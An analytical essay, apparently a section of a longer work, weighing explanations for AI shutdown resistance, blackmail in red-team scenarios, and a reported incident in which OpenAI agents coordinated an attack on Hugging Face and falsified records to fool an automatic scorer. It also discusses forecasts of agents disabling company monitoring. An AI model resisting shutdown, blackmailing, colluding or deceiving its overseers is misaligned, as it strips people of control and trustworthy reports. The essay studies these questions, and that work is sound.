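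| DeepMind's instructions remove the resistance | Surprising | Expected if the pull of the task is moderate | Expected |
| Models comply once the task is finished | Surprising | Expected | Expected |
| Models comply under clear instructions even when told they will be wiped | Surprising | Expected | Expected |
| Telling models they "will never run again" increases resistance | Expected | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
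| Models obey less when the instruction is in the system prompt | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Surprising |

The dramatic first result, which most of the headlines were based on, provides almost no evidence for one explanation over another. All three explanations make it likely, so the likelihood ratios are close to one.

The test in which shutdown came after the task is far more useful. A model with a general drive for self-preservation would have as much reason to resist after the last problem as before it. If such a drive caused resistance in 1 per cent of runs, the chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs would be about 1 in 23,000. If it caused resistance in one run in 1,000, the chance would be 37 per cent. So the result counts heavily against a drive strong enough to explain what Palisade saw, but hardly at all against a faint one. Repeating the same test 1,000 times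 also doesn't show how a model would behave in other situations.

One result does favour R. Palisade found that models resisted shutdown more when it told them they would never run again, as TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* also reports. Resistance did not rise when DeepMind warned its models that they would be wiped and replaced, but DeepMind had already told them that shutdown took priority. Perhaps a threat to the model matters only when its instructions don't say what takes priority, which would fit a weak preference for staying on. Or the threat may have made the scene look more like a story about a rebellious machine, and the model continued the story. Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional.

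The other two explanations are harder to choose between, partly because they work together. Unclear instructions can explain why a model had a conflict to resolve, but not why it so often resolved the conflict in favour of the maths. Explaining that requires something like a learned tendency to finish tasks. Grok 4's rate of 67 per cent is the best evidence for such a tendency, since an instruction to allow shutdown even at the expense of the task isn't very ambiguous. Ambiguity is a better explanation for Gemini, whose resistance disappeared once the instructions were clear enough.

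None of the three predicts the effect of the system prompt. If models resisted shutdown because it was unclear which instruction took priority, putting the shutdown instruction at the level they are trained to obey should have reduced the resistance. The result would fit if models give more weight to whichever message contains the task. But this explanation was fitted to the result afterwards, like the force chosen to produce a reading of 39, so it needs its own test, and the effect of the system prompt remains unexplained for now.

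### What the two sides disagreed about

Palisade had listed survival as one hypothesis among several. In its July report, it wrote that the "never run again" result suggested models would show survival-oriented behaviour in some circumstances, but that this was hard to interpret. In an update that autumn, quoted by Live Science, Palisade wrote that neither survival nor ambiguity could be the whole explanation. It thought the most likely cause was reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for its results. This may have taught some models to put completing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully.

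One of Palisade's researchers later objected to people describing DeepMind's work as a refutation. The researcher wrote that Palisade had never claimed the resistance came from an overall survival motive, and that Nanda had agreed in discussion with Palisade that something like a drive to complete tasks was a large part of the cause. DeepMind had produced strong evidence against the survival hypothesis, which headlines had promoted but Palisade had not adopted.

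The remaining dispute concerns instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to take some of the same intermediate steps. Staying switched on is the standard example, because a system that is off can't achieve much. In the discussion under the post, Nanda distinguished two forms. In the narrow form, a model acts to stop a shutdown because the shutdown would prevent it from doing its current task. In the general form, training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. Nanda thought the narrow form and ordinary instruction-following were enough to explain everything in the experiment. He did not rule out the general form, but no longer considered the experiment evidence for it.

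Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, likewise attributes such behaviour to the pursuit of goals by systems that have tools and are aware of their situation, rather than to a survival instinct. In Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, the psychologist Peter J. Marshall compares AI models to a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low. Nobody sees this as a threat to humanity, he says, because the behaviour is simple and its designers built it in. AI models are more complex, he adds, but for them staying on could be a means to an end.

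Some commenters thought the word "ambiguity" made the result sound too harmless. One argued that the models had worked out that shutdown would obstruct their goal, but had not found this reason strong enough to override an explicit order against acting on it. On this view the narrow form is the one to worry about, because a model could resist shutdown without a lasting wish to survive if it works out that staying on is useful each time someone gives it a goal.

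Nanda replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If developers can set a model's goals and limits in each session, they can tell it that allowing shutdown always takes priority. He called a model that adopts the goals in its instructions a powerful and dangerous tool, and a model with its own goals a dangerous agent. The commenter expected roughly the same risk from both, because people can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut in advance. Another commenter asked whether a general instruction to obey the user's intent would have stopped the resistance. Nanda thought it wouldn't have, because the model couldn't tell what the user intended in such a strange situation. That answer somewhat weakens his case, because DeepMind's wording worked by naming the behaviour it had to prevent.

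Another commenter doubted that the instructions had been ambiguous, arguing that someone told to take a maths quiz, and to let go of their pen if anyone comes to take it, wouldn't hide the pen. A reply from DeepMind's side compared the test to an escape room, where a warning that taking the key will end the game might well be part of the puzzle. Gemini's reasoning fits this comparison. But if models treat the test as a game, their behaviour in it, whether they resist or comply, is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a real shutdown.

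Google DeepMind and Palisade agreed on more than the commenters did. Both groups' views imply that a user who forgets to mention shutdown may have a problem. Google DeepMind regarded the behaviour as a sign of accident risk, where unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended. Palisade answered the charge of ambiguity in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* by saying that models will often face conflicting instructions in the real world.

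Palisade's researcher also wrote that, with enough searching, people can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, and perhaps one that produces almost any behaviour. So it matters that Palisade found resistance on about its second attempt, which readers couldn't have known from a published result. Selection is also a concern for DeepMind's wording, which it revised after watching Gemini fail, but it guarded against this by applying the finished wording to o3 and o4-mini.

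### Tests on newer models

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models in October 2026 using a different method. They took recordings of AI models working on software, inserted a message telling the model to stop, and looked at what it did next. The model could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or check a digital signature to see whether the message came from its trusted operator. There was no shutdown mechanism to interfere with, so the study did not replicate Palisade's experiment, but it covered many more tasks, with 63,000 tests in all.

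Most models nearly always stopped. Non-compliance averaged 0.8 and 3.6 per cent on two standard sets of programming tasks and 1.4 per cent on sessions recorded from real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on one of the standard sets. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent, and Grok 4.6, a successor to Palisade's most resistant model, never exceeded 0.4 per cent.

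In an earlier round, the models had no way to check who had sent the message. On the set of tasks where Qwen did worst, its rate without the signature check was 47.5 per cent. Fable 5's was 23 per cent, whereas it was zero with the check. This suggests a fourth explanation, that some models continue because they doubt the order is genuine. Such doubt can be sensible. When the researchers hid a stop message in a file that the model had to read, as an attacker might, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs and Fable 5 in only one. The two rounds aren't cleanly comparable, though, because the later one also named a trusted operator and added a reminder about the signature check to every stop message. This extra prompting may have made models more likely to stop for reasons unrelated to doubt.

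Doubt about the request's source can't explain the cases in which a model checked the signature, learned it was valid and still didn't stop. These made up 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses in the developers' sessions. In one case on the standard tasks, Kimi K3 confirmed a request and then postponed stopping because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. The order was clear and its source was certain, so the model seems to have been pursuing the task. The 61 per cent probably overstates the problem, since about a fifth of the non-compliant responses in those sessions agreed to stop even though they chose the "postpone" option.

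In the developers' sessions, models failed to comply with a plain order to stop 2.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent when told that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the work. A drive for self-preservation gives no reason to expect this difference, since neither message mentioned terminating the model, but pursuit of the task does, because a cancelled task is no longer worth finishing. The evidence is modest because Qwen produced much of the gap and other requests gave different patterns on other tasks.

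Biyani and colleagues point out that they tested only goals given in the models' instructions. Their method can't show how a model would behave if training had given it a harmful goal of its own. A model that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would also get a perfect score.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test designed specifically for self-preservation. The model sees the same performance figures in two roles, once as the system in use, which faces termination, and once as its proposed replacement. The test measures how often the model recommends keeping the existing system in the first role and replacing it in the second. Neither unclear priorities nor an unfinished task would obviously cause this reversal. But a model might argue for whichever side it has been given, as a debater does, so R still has a competing explanation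 even under this design.

### From resistance to catastrophe

Some people cite these findings to support the more ambitious claim that advanced AI threatens humanity's survival. Thorstad sets out their reasoning in steps.

1. Some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations.
2. So, without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations.
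3. So, without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.
4. So it is difficult to design a competent AI system that would shut down on request in those circumstances.

He expects opponents to accept the first two steps. The experiments support the first step, as do others in which models blackmailed a fictional supervisor who planned to switch them off. The second is a cautious extrapolation. It fits the results from October 2026, in which no model complied in every scenario.

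Even if step 3 were true, step 4 would not follow, because step 3 is about what happens if designers do little, while step 4 is about what they can do. Similarly, a car can't stop safely without brakes, but brakes are not especially hard to build. Defenders of the argument therefore need separate evidence that the known remedies fail, and Thorstad notes that some defenders try to provide it.

He gives four reasons for stopping short of step 3. One is that Palisade's task involved no catastrophe, or even any significant harm. This point is correct and important. Human extinction would set back many goals, so a system with such goals would have a reason to stop that a model doing arithmetic doesn't have.

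Because of the same gap, low rates of resistance are not reassuring either. Suppose 1 per cent of future systems have badly faulty goals and resist shutdown half the time, while the rest resist once in 1,000 times. Tests on all of them would find an average rate of about 0.6 per cent. But if nine in ten of the situations that could end in catastrophe involve faulty systems, the rate in those situations is 45 per cent. These figures are invented and don't support step 3, but they show that resistance in ordinary tasks is weak evidence for or against it.

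Thorstad also objects that Palisade's work is a single study of a single task. That objection is now weaker. BlueDot and DeepMind add little variety because they used much the same task as Palisade, but Biyani and colleagues found some non-compliance in three collections of software work. This makes the first two steps more secure but doesn't help with step 3, because failing to stop work on a program is no closer to a catastrophe than failing to stop work on a maths problem. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence for self-preservation as only "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence has serious limitations, not that the risk is small.

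His third reason is that the problem is largely with Grok 4, and that most of the results for the other twelve models might count against widespread resistance. This argument relies on the runs in which the instruction to allow shutdown was in the user's message. With the instruction in the system prompt, o4-mini resisted in almost a quarter of runs, and without any instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted nearly as often as Grok 4. In the newer tests, Grok 4's successor was among the models that resisted least, and Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi had the highest rates of resistance. So the behaviour varies between models and from one generation to the next, but it isn't limited to one company's product.

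Finally, Thorstad cites DeepMind's success in removing the resistance with clearer instructions. DeepMind tested its wording on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, but not on Grok 4, which Thorstad, in his third reason, blames for most of the problem. Palisade's strictest wording partly makes up for this omission, since it reduced Grok 4's rate of resistance to 2 per cent. Both results show that people can prevent resistance when they foresee the shutdown and know what instructions to write. Experiments with maths problems could not settle whether people would foresee the need to shut down a system whose actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

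## How disputes about AI risk treat puzzling model behaviour

People who argue about AI risk disagree even about which hypothesis is T and which is R, because no theory of why AI models behave as they do is nearly as well supported as Newton's law was when Mercury strayed from its predicted path. Astronomers then agreed that Newton's law was the established theory.

Many sceptics take T to be the view that odd behaviour has an ordinary cause, namely the model's instructions, imitation of its training data or a badly designed test. R is then the hypothesis that the model is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Many people who worry about AI instead take T to be the view that training capable systems to get results will often give them unintended goals, so the claim that needs special support is that a particular system is safe.

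### How the default shifts the burden of proof

Sceptics and researchers worried about AI risk can each put most of the burden of proof on the other side. A sceptic who presumes that an alarming result has an ordinary cause can set it aside until someone has ruled out every ordinary explanation, while a worried researcher can set aside a reassuring result until someone has shown that the model would behave equally well outside a test.

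Suppose a scheming model is five times as likely to produce a particular test result as a model that isn't scheming. The table shows how people with different defaults should respond to that result.

| Probability of scheming beforehand | After one such result | After three independent ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 56% |
| 20% | 56% | 97% |
| 50% | 83% | 99% |

After three results, even someone who started at 1 per cent should think scheming more likely than not. If the two sides agreed about the likelihoods, the default would therefore matter less as evidence accumulated. They rarely agree, because the scheming hypothesis implies little about how a model would behave in tests. A scheming model might break the rules or behave perfectly until it had more to gain.

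Anyone who counts a broken rule as evidence that a model is scheming must also count good behaviour as some evidence that it isn't, because the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to one under each hypothesis. That evidence may be weak. Suppose a scheming model would break the rules in 10 per cent of tests and an ordinary model in 2 per cent. A broken rule then favours scheming by 5 to 1, while good behaviour favours the ordinary model by 98 to 90, or about 1.09 to 1. It would take about 19 clean, independent tests to cancel one bad one.

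Neither side can justifiably call its view the established theory. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise the existing evidence for scheming but accept that there are good theoretical reasons to expect it. Systems that learn from rewards often exploit badly specified ones, the text that models learn from is full of human deception, and models already set themselves intermediate goals that nobody gave them. Scheming should therefore get a much higher prior probability than a ghost in the cellar. On the other side, most of the models in Biyani and colleagues' shutdown tests nearly always stopped when told to. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) say that the field arguably has no paradigm in Kuhn's sense yet.

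### What went wrong with talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI scheming with attempts to teach language to apes. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee named Washoe. She learned 132 signs in the first few years and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Francine Patterson taught a gorilla, Koko, more than 1,000 signs. By 1978 many researchers thought people would soon be able to talk to apes.

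When the psychologist Herbert Terrace began working with a chimpanzee he called Nim Chimpsky, he shared other researchers' hope that apes could learn language. He recorded every exchange between Nim and the trainers, but the recordings showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs asking for an orange over and over. Terrace proposed that the apes had simply learned that producing a lot of signs brought food or tickling sooner. After he published his results, funding for the research collapsed.

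The story of Washoe signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan shows why the anecdotes had been so misleading. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed the two words separately because both water and a bird were in front of her. Nobody had worked out how often apt combinations of signs would occur by chance.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in much of the work on scheming. One is reliance on anecdotes, such as the well-known story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model, because it had no web access.

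Many studies also lack the comparisons needed to test premise 3, that R makes the observation more probable than T does. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to certain questions, and the models did, as we would expect if models follow instructions. In another study, researchers reported that models cheated at chess, but they counted some unexpected moves as cheating, and those moves might just have been bad. The evidence was much better for one model, o3, which tried to rewrite the board position in 74 per cent of games.

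Their other two complaints are that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and that they describe models in language suited to people with beliefs and desires. To show how much a frightening story can add to the interpretation of a model's behaviour, they imagine a model that is instructed to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better. If it wavers between the two, nobody would consider it a threat to humanity. Yet a model that wavers between finishing its task and shutting down may also be responding to conflicting instructions.

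The dessert comparison is a good test of why a model resists shutdown. Whatever the cause, a model that does not reliably obey an order to stop could do damage.

Summerfield and colleagues also warn that a small, close community of worried people produces most of this research. That is a reason to ask how many unremarkable results went unpublished, but only a weak reason to doubt a published result that others can repeat. Companies that sell AI models, meanwhile, have an incentive to prefer innocent explanations. The complaint about rigour is also slightly out of date. In 2025, as far as they could tell, none of the main studies they cited had been peer reviewed, but the shutdown study has since appeared in a journal.

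### What one case of blackmail can refute

The best example of the disagreement is a set of blackmail experiments that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2025. A model played an assistant at a fictional company and had a goal to pursue. It learned from emails that an employee who might block the goal was having an affair, and in some runs it used the affair to blackmail him.

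Summerfield and colleagues object that the scenario closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often models would do such things in ordinary use.

A researcher who worked on the blackmail study agreed that it did not represent normal use and said the team had stated this prominently. The aim was red-teaming, which means deliberately searching for a system's failures. On this view, a study's need for controls depends on what it claims. The table is based on that reply, except for the last row, which is added here.

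| Claim | What one striking case shows | Need for controls |
|---|---|---|
| The model never does this | The claim is false | Low |
| The model can do this | The claim is true, unless luck could explain the case | Moderate |
| The model often does this | Very little | High |
| The model does this because of a hidden goal | Very little | High |

The reply is correct about the first row. "The model never blackmails anyone" is a prohibition in Popper's sense, so one clear case refutes it, however contrived the scenario. Developers can use such cases to tell customers about known failures.

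Refuting the claim that a model would never blackmail anyone does not support any particular explanation of why this one did. The model may have blackmailed the employee because its training left it with a harmful goal, because it took its assigned goal too seriously, or because the emails read like a thriller and it continued the plot. All three explanations make blackmail fairly probable in this scenario, so researchers would have to change the scenario to choose between them, for instance by removing the assigned goal or making the emails duller. As with the voting models that Gelman and Shalizi improved, a failure can be real and important even if it doesn't show which rival to adopt.

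The two sides disagree more sharply about language. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being willing to hurt anyone after the show. The other side replies that if a model plays characters, it makes sense to describe a character's beliefs and desires, and that the most important character is the helpful assistant users normally meet. Deception is also hard to define without mentioning what the deceiver believes.

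The actor comparison is also weak because an actor's gun fires blanks, whereas a model with access to a real email account would send a real threat even if it was playing a part. Role-play is a serious explanation of the model's behaviour, and it predicts that this will change when the role does. But the explanation does little to reduce the harm to the person who receives the email.

### Matching claims to evidence

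Gupta and colleagues, who work at ETH Zurich, offer a way to keep these questions apart. They propose three levels of evidence.

- Behavioural evidence shows what a model does. It supports claims of the form "in this setting, by this measure, the model does this at this rate".
- Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has some effect that matters for safety, such as misleading real users, in circumstances like those of actual use.
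- Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens. It requires an intervention, such as changing the instructions, the training or something inside the model, along with tests of other explanations.

In the argument from an anomaly, behavioural evidence bears on whether E occurred, and causal evidence bears on whether R explains it better than T. Functional evidence bears on neither, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do. Researchers need not establish these levels in a fixed order. They can show why a model does something, for example, without showing that it does any harm.

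One example of good causal evidence comes from research on how models refuse harmful requests. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to produce refusals. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing, and their general abilities stayed almost the same. Studies of deception or self-preservation seldom provide causal evidence this strong, though readers often assume they do.

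Gupta and colleagues' own experiments show that even behavioural evidence can be unreliable. Two of them concern "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers usually have another AI model judge the answers. Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers in several ways, varying the judge and small details such as whether a score exactly on the threshold counts. The proportion judged misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. If one team reports 4 per cent and another reports 12, the gap may therefore come from the scoring and not from any difference between the models.

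A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave misaligned answers in 5.88 per cent of its coherent responses after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and in 4.52 per cent after training on toilet humour and the like. Both kinds of material were unusual but harmless, so if training on insecure code produces a rate of 6 per cent, the insecurity of the code may have nothing to do with it. A rate of 30 per cent would be harder to dismiss. The result still isn't entirely reassuring, because it suggests that developers can damage a model's behaviour with material that looks innocent.

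A third experiment tested probes, simple programs designed to detect deception from a model's internal activity. The probes often raised a false alarm when a model was being sarcastic, translating someone else's lie or playing a game in which every answer had to be wrong. They seem to have detected falsehood or a certain style of text rather than an attempt to mislead.

### The attack on Hugging Face

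The argument had concerned invented companies until July 2026, when it turned to an incident involving a real one. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software by using one particular flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a shared system where they could leave messages. Within five days about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

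At first, people thought the agents were looking for the answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* gave this explanation in July, before the evidence was public. OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the agents' records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents already had a general method for producing correct answers. But in their written reasoning, the agents assumed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had used a forbidden method. They seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as the investigators could tell,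 OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to evade.

The evidence about motives comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour of recruitment. An AI model read their reasoning and labelled the motives it found, often several per agent.

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
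| Shared resources or login details | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive seemed to be understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully.

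The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. This rarely stopped them, although one agent refused to take part and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. A search of about 1,300 records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. The agents put far more effort into hiding things from the scorer. In at least 7 per cent of the records, an agent had falsified actions, always in small and fairly obvious tests.

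The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI set its scope, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done anything worse. OpenAI could also remove confidential material, though the investigators wrote that every important omission was mentioned. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an unreleased model that the investigators could not question or test. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators had to rely on to analyse the records. Its summaries were sometimes uncritically favourable to the agents, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

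Someone might therefore say that the agents had a hidden goal and that GPT-5.6 Sol covered it up. This explanation has the weakness Keeley sees in bad conspiracy theories, because it accounts for missing evidence by adding another conspirator. But the suspicion has some basis, since copies of that model had just cooperated with other agents in conduct that their reasoning identified as forbidden. Having another company's model repeat the analysis would be better than trusting the first analysis or assuming a cover-up.

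### An investigator's change of mind and the case for calm

Cotra was more alarmed after the investigation. She had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately, and had thought that talk of agents leaving notes for each other might be a misunderstanding. She had also assumed that they wanted the answers. Instead, she found hundreds of agents working together on long projects, some risking failure at their own tasks to get information for the rest. She also found a sustained effort to falsify records.

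She compared the incident with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, when a typical case was a single agent altering a test so that its program would pass. She judged it to be more than halfway from there to an AI takeover. She thought that within another six months, agents would probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company. Such an operation might disable the company's monitoring, recruit later models and gradually gain control of the company's work.

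Cotra's observations are strong evidence against the view that AI agents can cheat only in small, isolated ways. The forecast is much less secure, because it extends a trend from very few points and there is no scale for measuring partial progress towards a takeover. Cotra accepts that the agents made little effort to hide from people. She thinks they could easily have tried harder, which may be true, but the investigation did not test it.

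Others attribute the incident mainly to OpenAI's engineering. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, told Live Science that the failure happened because people had relaxed some of the normal security controls, underestimated what the model could do and designed a test that rewarded success, not because the AI wanted to hack something. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls it more of a systems problem than an alignment problem, and would like it written up in the dry style of an air-crash report. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, argues that describing the agents as if they were human protects serious technical blunders from scrutiny.

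Later details strengthen this case. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that 198 of the test's 989 tasks were unsolved by any model before the incident, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. On those figures, an unsolved task was about 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. (Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* gives the number of tasks as 898, which hardly changes the result.) OpenAI also found that complex cheating had succeeded in earlier training runs, which reinforced it. OpenAI had trained its models on some tasks in which agents could delegate work to one another, which may help explain why they cooperated so readily.

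On this account, the agents' training had rewarded cheating and taught them some cooperation. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks in a hacking test and failed to keep them apart. This explanation of the attack doesn't require a mysterious motive.

This is a good explanation, but it is less comforting than it sounds. Buckley thought the models pursued the task they had been given, but their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw and warned that other methods would fail. Their goal was a passing score, even at the expense of the task, and OpenAI did not intend that goal. They pursued it strategically and concealed what they were doing from the scorer. By the usual definition, that comes close to scheming, though it is very different from a secret plan to seize power. Some of the disagreement about whether the agents "went rogue" is therefore about whether people mean this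 kind of behaviour or a plan to seize power.

### Hidden goals and separate excuses

People in these disputes often make the mistake of seeing a hidden goal behind every oddity. The Hugging Face evidence counts against a lasting goal such as gaining power. An agent with that goal would have had much the same reason to join the message board discussion whether or not its task was possible, yet the discussion was almost entirely about tasks that no model had solved. This is partly because an agent that solves its task stops work and has less time to find the message board. But agents seeking power would also have had more reason to deceive the people at OpenAI than a scorer.

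The agents' willingness to take risks for other agents is harder to explain as pursuit of a score, because an agent gains nothing from a method discovered after its own run has ended. Some of the volunteers had already seen a forbidden answer and assumed they would fail anyway, so they had little to lose. For the others, the explanation needs something more. One researcher suggested that it might be a habit of cooperation learned in training, but the investigators could not pursue this. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters also argues that reward hacking, the technical term for this kind of cheating, does not fully explain the agents' behaviour, and points to how they shared methods with one another.

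The opposite error is to explain every incident separately. One test had an ambiguous prompt, another had impossible tasks, and a third had a leaky barrier. Each explanation may be correct, but people who only explain incidents one at a time can miss a common cause. OpenAI's researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and similar boards have turned up in incidents involving other companies' agents. Fortune (2026) reports that METR could not confidently measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities because the model tried to cheat so often. A faulty set-up explains why agents could cheat, but not why so many did.

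We cannot tell how strong the common cause is by counting incidents, because companies publish the incidents but seldom the number of faulty set-ups in which nothing happened. A list of suspicious details likewise means little until we know how many details someone checked. The number of incidents may also rise simply because more agents are running or people are looking harder.

Even within the Hugging Face incident, it is hard to choose a denominator for the rate at which agents joined the attack. The 1,200 agents that used the message board were at most a few per cent of those that OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it. Most agents never found the board, so the low figure understates how readily agents joined an attack when they had the chance. The high figure overstates it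 because the agents that found the board were mostly the ones already looking for ways to cheat.

The explanation that fits best on present evidence is that training taught these models to get a passing score in ways their developers did not want. It connects the incidents without assuming a secret plan. Researchers could test it by giving copies of a model the same impossible tasks and rewarding some copies as much for reporting that a task can't be done as for passing it. If those copies still cheated, the cheating would need another explanation.

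### Precaution without belief

People often act against dangers they think improbable, as anyone does who insures a house. A precaution is worth its cost on average if

p × r × H > c

A precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than the probability of the dangerous explanation, multiplied by the harm that would follow if it were true and by the share of that harm the precaution would prevent. Suppose a precaution costs £2 million and would prevent half of a £1 billion loss. It is worthwhile if the probability of the dangerous explanation is above 0.4 per cent. An anomaly that favours that explanation by 5 to 1 could raise its probability from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, which would justify the precaution even though the explanation was still almost certainly false. A company can therefore guard against a hypothesis it doesn't believe, just as scientists can pursue one.

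Gupta and colleagues set out the case for acting early. Waiting for strong evidence may be unwise if missing a real danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. Calls for more evidence continued to delay regulation of tobacco, fossil fuels and ozone-depleting chemicals long after the harm was apparent. Risks from AI may be especially easy to neglect because they are new and hard to measure.

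Critics can reply that the formula gives too much power to anyone with a frightening story. If H is the death of all eight billion people, a probability of one in a billion amounts to eight expected deaths, and someone could always invent another catastrophe that is equally likely. Nobody can tell one in a billion from one in a trillion, yet the decision may depend on the difference. Money and attention devoted to an imaginary danger are also unavailable for real ones.

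Precautions can make it harder to find out the truth. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model responsible for most of it, and closed it to researchers. This was sensible if the model was dangerous, but it also prevented investigators from running experiments that might have shown why the model behaved as it did.

Gupta and colleagues answer that caution and rigour are compatible. Behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not describing an uncertain explanation as settled. Doing so wastes limited resources and eventually makes safety researchers lose credibility.

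This argument is persuasive for precautions that require little sacrifice, especially those that help whichever explanation is right. Keeping agents properly isolated and letting them stop when a task is impossible would have been worthwhile after the Hugging Face attack, whether its cause was careless engineering, a learned habit of cheating or something more sinister. Halting the development of a whole class of models would require far more sacrifice, and its value depends heavily on how probable the sinister explanation is and whether less drastic measures would work. People who propose or oppose a halt need defensible estimates of both.
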